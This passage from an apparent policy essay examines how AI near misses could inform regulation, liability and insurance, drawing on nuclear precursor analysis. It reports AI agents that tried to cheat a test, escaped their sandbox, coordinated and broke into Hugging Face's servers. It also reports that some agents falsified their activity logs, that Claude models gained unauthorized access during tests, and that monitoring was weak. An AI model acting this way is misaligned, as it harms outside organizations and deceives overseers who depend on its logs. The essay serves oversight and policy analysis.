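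Near misses could show much sooner than catastrophes whether catastrophes happen on average once a century or once every thousand years. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe. A decade would then bring an average of ten near misses at the higher rate and one at the lower rate. If near misses follow a Poisson distribution, the chance that a complete record of the decade contains at least five is about 97 percent at the higher rate and 0.4 percent at the lower one.

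This comparison depends on the ratio of 100 near misses to each catastrophe, and nobody knows the real ratio for AI. If failures in the dangerous world escalate so fast that it has only 10 near misses per catastrophe, it will have about one near miss per decade, the same as the safer world. The reported count will also be the same if the ratio really is 100 but companies in the dangerous world report only a tenth of their near misses. The ratio can also change over time, because a company that learns from a near miss makes the matching catastrophe less likely.

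### How the nuclear regulator weighs near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not assume a fixed ratio. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how close individual failures at nuclear plants came to damaging the reactor's core. Plant operators must report certain safety failures, normally within 60 days. The programme's analysts take what failed as given, then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would also have gone wrong. They call an event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

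For example, suppose a plant finds that one of its two emergency generators was broken for a month. The core would have been damaged only if the plant had also lost outside power that month (say, a 1 in 100 chance), the second generator had failed (1 in 20), and the staff had missed the deadline for restoring power (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage, so the event is a precursor but not a significant one.

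In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, 120 times the chance in the generator example. The two events would carry equal weight in a simple count of near misses.

Even with this much engineering knowledge, the estimates are disputable. The programme's first report, in 1982, used events from the 1970s to estimate roughly one core-damage accident every few hundred reactor-years. The industry argued at the time that this was far too high, and American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without such an accident. But the plants also became safer, partly because operators learned from events like these, so the later record doesn't settle whether the original estimate was too high.

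Nuclear engineers know the steps between a broken generator and a melted core because they designed the plant. Nobody has a comparable account of the steps between an AI agent cheating on a test and the deaths of thousands of people. One expert might put the probability that one leads to the other at one in ten thousand and another at one in a billion, and no data would settle the disagreement. AI near misses can still show that a kind of failure happens, that a safeguard didn't stop it and that it is becoming more common, but they can't yet be used to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

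People cannot learn from near misses they never hear about. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so nothing melted. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor wrote memos warning that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania when a valve stuck open there in March 1979. They made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

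### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI near miss so far happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including an unreleased research model that did most of what followed. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, taking actions on their own, in an environment that should have had no internet access.

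OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat. Almost all the tasks they discussed with each other were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents got out of the test environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and went looking for the answers. Over the weekend of July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some agents refused, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

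The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many of them already had the answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing |
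| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity on the company's own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its monitoring software, which also uses AI, picked up the intrusion. The company shut the attackers out and reported them to law enforcement, but didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is consistent with the July 19 alert, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the break-in and announced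 it.

By the measure used for the tyres and the ignition switch, OpenAI had a usable record about six weeks before the attack. The team that noticed the messages in late May knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been. The managers who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

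OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company has been improving its monitors with hindsight. If it is roughly right, though, deciding to monitor these tests was harder than detecting the danger.

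The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They established a lot about the agents, including that some had falsified parts of their own activity logs, but much less about OpenAI. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had handled what it knew. The best public account of the incident therefore contains little about what the company knew, which is what discovery in a lawsuit is best at revealing.

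### Below the threshold

California says none of this had to be reported to the state. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the office that receives SB 53 reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

That reading is open to argument. Nobody was hurt, so the only category that could apply was a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the conditions for that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the law's exception for tests arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure that the agents had been deceptive, since in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide. They think the hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

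Later evidence bears on both doubts. The investigators found the falsified logs, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of losing control of its models. Both reports came out 16 days after Snow spoke. Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out that the law is circular, because it requires a report only if an incident meets conditions that often can't be judged until someone has investigated and reported it.

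OpenAI asked for a broader law that August. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to Constantin. Its proposal would also require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised the question of how often similar incidents had happened at companies that hadn't disclosed them, which officials couldn't answer. Part of the answer came within days. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three cases in which they had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta also disclosed incidents.

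Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company's first search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. Staff discovered it in August, when they found more relevant records while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents had gone unnoticed in its files, one of them for seven months, until another company's embarrassment and an outsider's request prompted staff to look. A low count of near misses before July 2026 would therefore have mainly reflected that nobody was looking for them.

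Most of the 481 million records came from settings where a break-in was impossible or very unlikely, so the four incidents among them don't give a useful rate. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provide a better denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations. That is 21 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the usual safeguards were off, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary users. But an official could compare it with the next model's rate in the same exercise, which isn't possible with a list of incidents.

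### The states go to court

State attorneys general had stronger powers than the office that receives SB 53 reports. On August 3, 15 states led by Iowa demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the states also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, and that Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws.

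Eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety on October 14, and their complaints also cited the incident. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints rely on OpenAI's own admissions. Seven of the states use the incident as another example of OpenAI's products being less safe than the company claims. Iowa's separate claim is about the testing of autonomous agents itself. If an Iowa court accepts it, the state could investigate dangerous tests without first finding an injured resident or a misleading advertisement.

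On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over hacking by its AI agents that summer. He accused the company of violating the state's unfair competition law and of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim over conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. Bonta argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

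A state can sue without an injured plaintiff, so these suits can address near misses that private lawsuits usually can't. But so far they have produced few new facts. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI before suing, and complains that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says it has withheld the full list of incidents it knows about.

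California counts about 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that the press coverage doesn't explain what the 80 were. OpenAI says that most of the cases it has identified were minor, with little or no effect, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Both sides could be right, since eighty minor escapes and one serious break-in would roughly fit the pattern that a theory of near misses predicts. But without the list, nobody can assess the incidents as the NRC assesses generator failures. A court may eventually force OpenAI to hand it over, which would be a useful result of the lawsuit but would come long after a mandatory report.

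### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to collect damages. Since no court could make the developer pay after such a harm, he proposes collecting the money earlier, by adding punitive damages when the developer causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe.

Let *q* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, *H* the harm beyond what the developer could pay, and *r* the chance of a smaller accident that does lead to a successful lawsuit. The developer will face the whole expected cost if the punitive damages in the smaller case are

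*D = qH/r*

Suppose *q* is 1 in 100,000, *H* is $5 trillion and *r* is 1 in 100. Then *D* is $5 billion, even if the accident did only $20 million of damage. A developer that expected to pay $5 billion would spend far more on preventing both the accident and the related catastrophe.

The size of the award depends on *q*, which can't be determined from ten years without a catastrophe. A jury would award $50 billion if it believed an expert who put *q* at 1 in 10,000, but $500 million if it believed one who put it at 1 in a million. The $5 billion award also raises a constitutional problem, because it would be 250 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be lawful. Courts also normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit that Weil would remove.

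The proposal would change what lawsuits reveal. Plaintiffs' lawyers would have to prove how large a risk the developer took, so they would demand its internal estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, which plaintiffs in ordinary injury cases have no reason to request. That would also give developers a reason not to make such estimates, as in Wagner's argument about untested chemicals.

Weil's proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first and a victim who wants to sue. The break-in at Hugging Face comes close to the case Weil has in mind, because it did modest damage and was plausibly connected to something much worse. But Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked the company. A victim that depends on the industry's goodwill may prefer cooperation or a private settlement to a trial. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe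 itself, there will be no earlier case in which a court could award damages for the risk.

### What insurers would want to know

Weil would require insurance, and insurers would have to estimate the risk before any accident in order to set a price. Suppose the law requires a $1 billion policy. If the yearly chance of a claim is 1 percent, the insurer needs at least $10 million a year to break even. If the chance is 0.1 percent, $1 million is enough. An insurer that can tell which estimate is closer can undercut its rivals or avoid a ruinous customer.

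Insurers have learned to price some rare disasters. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several of them in 1992, they relied less on their recent losses and adopted models that simulate thousands of possible storms. But the modelers had a century of weather records and a good understanding of how storms work. An insurer of AI developers would have the companies' own tests, a few years of near misses and no agreed theory of how a near miss leads to a catastrophe, so it might charge a high premium or refuse to offer coverage.

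Because of its policy limit, an insurer with $1 billion at stake loses the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to study what would make the second so much worse.

American nuclear law deals with part of this problem by pooling liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the next layer, roughly $16 billion, and the law limits what they owe beyond that. Each owner therefore has a financial stake in how careful the others are. A similar pool would give Anthropic a financial reason to ask what OpenAI's agents had been doing in May. However, the limit removes the owners' financial reason to worry about anything worse. Frontier AI developers are also far fewer than reactors, which leaves fewer to share the bill, and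 they are fierce competitors with secrets to protect.

### Reporting what would surprise an official

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report the events that would most change the government's understanding of the risk. These could include unexpected behavior, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would let an agency revise the list, because an event that is alarming in 2026 may be routine and well understood by 2028.

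Incident reporting could be designed to limit the burden on companies. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice and explain the details once the problem is under control. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report. Companies could also pool their reports anonymously, so that the one that looked hardest for problems wouldn't appear to be the most dangerous. Anonymity would help companies report candidly, but it would hide differences between them that an insurer or a court would want to know about.

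The standard is vaguer than a list of injuries. A company can't be sure what would surprise an official, and it may face a penalty if it guesses wrong. The state office that administers SB 53 told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Officials could also overlook important reports, as NHTSA did with the trooper's explanation of the airbag failures.

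Secrecy also limits the benefit of reporting to state agencies, because some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a developer's internal use of its models. Arnold and Llerena object that the federal government, which would lead the response to a national security threat, might never see a warning sent to a state agency.

### Outside reviews of a developer's own risk estimate

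A reviewer can examine a developer's reasoning before there is any incident to report. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, step by step, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers, among other things, whether a model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One of its arguments is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This resembles inferring safety from a decade without disasters, but it is stronger evidence because Anthropic has studied those earlier models closely. However, Anthropic warns in the report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

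METR assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk in July had been low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that the safeguards or the training would have prevented one. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

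The conclusion cannot be relied on for long. A risk that is low because the models are limited will rise as they improve, and Anthropic and its rivals are working to improve them.

METR's review corrected an impression that nobody else outside the company could have checked, because readers of the public report could not have known about the withheld examples. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR says the company's comments led only to small changes, none of them to the conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because the public can't know how many other reviews, if any, have been blocked.

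Greater access led METR to disagree more sharply with Anthropic in a second review, published on November 5. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and this time METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's low estimate of the same risk. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

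A reviewer can catch a weak argument before anyone is hurt, whereas an injured plaintiff can sue only afterward. It is much harder to check whether the reviewer's own risk estimate is accurate. If METR puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the true chance is 1 percent, the next ten years will probably pass without a catastrophe, just as they probably would if METR were right.

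### Failures that nobody has listed

Tests, reports and reviews all tend to miss new kinds of problems, because somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety test that measured how well they could hack. OpenAI had checked the environment beforehand, but nobody had designed the test to find out whether hundreds of agents would organize themselves and leave.

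Reviews go out of date quickly for the same reason. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered the month ending March 16. The first known message between OpenAI's agents came eight weeks later, during the training of new models.

Legislators have to choose thresholds before they see the event they are worried about. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, partly because they thought its concerns "hypothetical". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. He may be right, but the bill never became law, so nobody knows how officials would have applied it. Wiener also wrote SB 53, whose threshold was too high to cover the first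 serious case.

People naturally respond to an incident by writing a rule about it, but that rule may not cover the next one. OpenAI's proposed amendment fits what happened in July, but not an agent that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the July one. The NRC had the same difficulty with nuclear reactors, which are much better understood. It had ordered plants like Davis-Besse to look for cracks around the openings in the reactor lid, and workers there found the hole while repairing those cracks. Neither the plant's owner nor the NRC had expected acid to eat through the lid, although it had probably been doing so for years.

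General law has an advantage here because it doesn't need a list of the events it covers. California could use the much older law of public nuisance against OpenAI over an event the state's new AI law didn't cover. But Attorney General Bonta first had to know about the event, and he did because Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to make it public.
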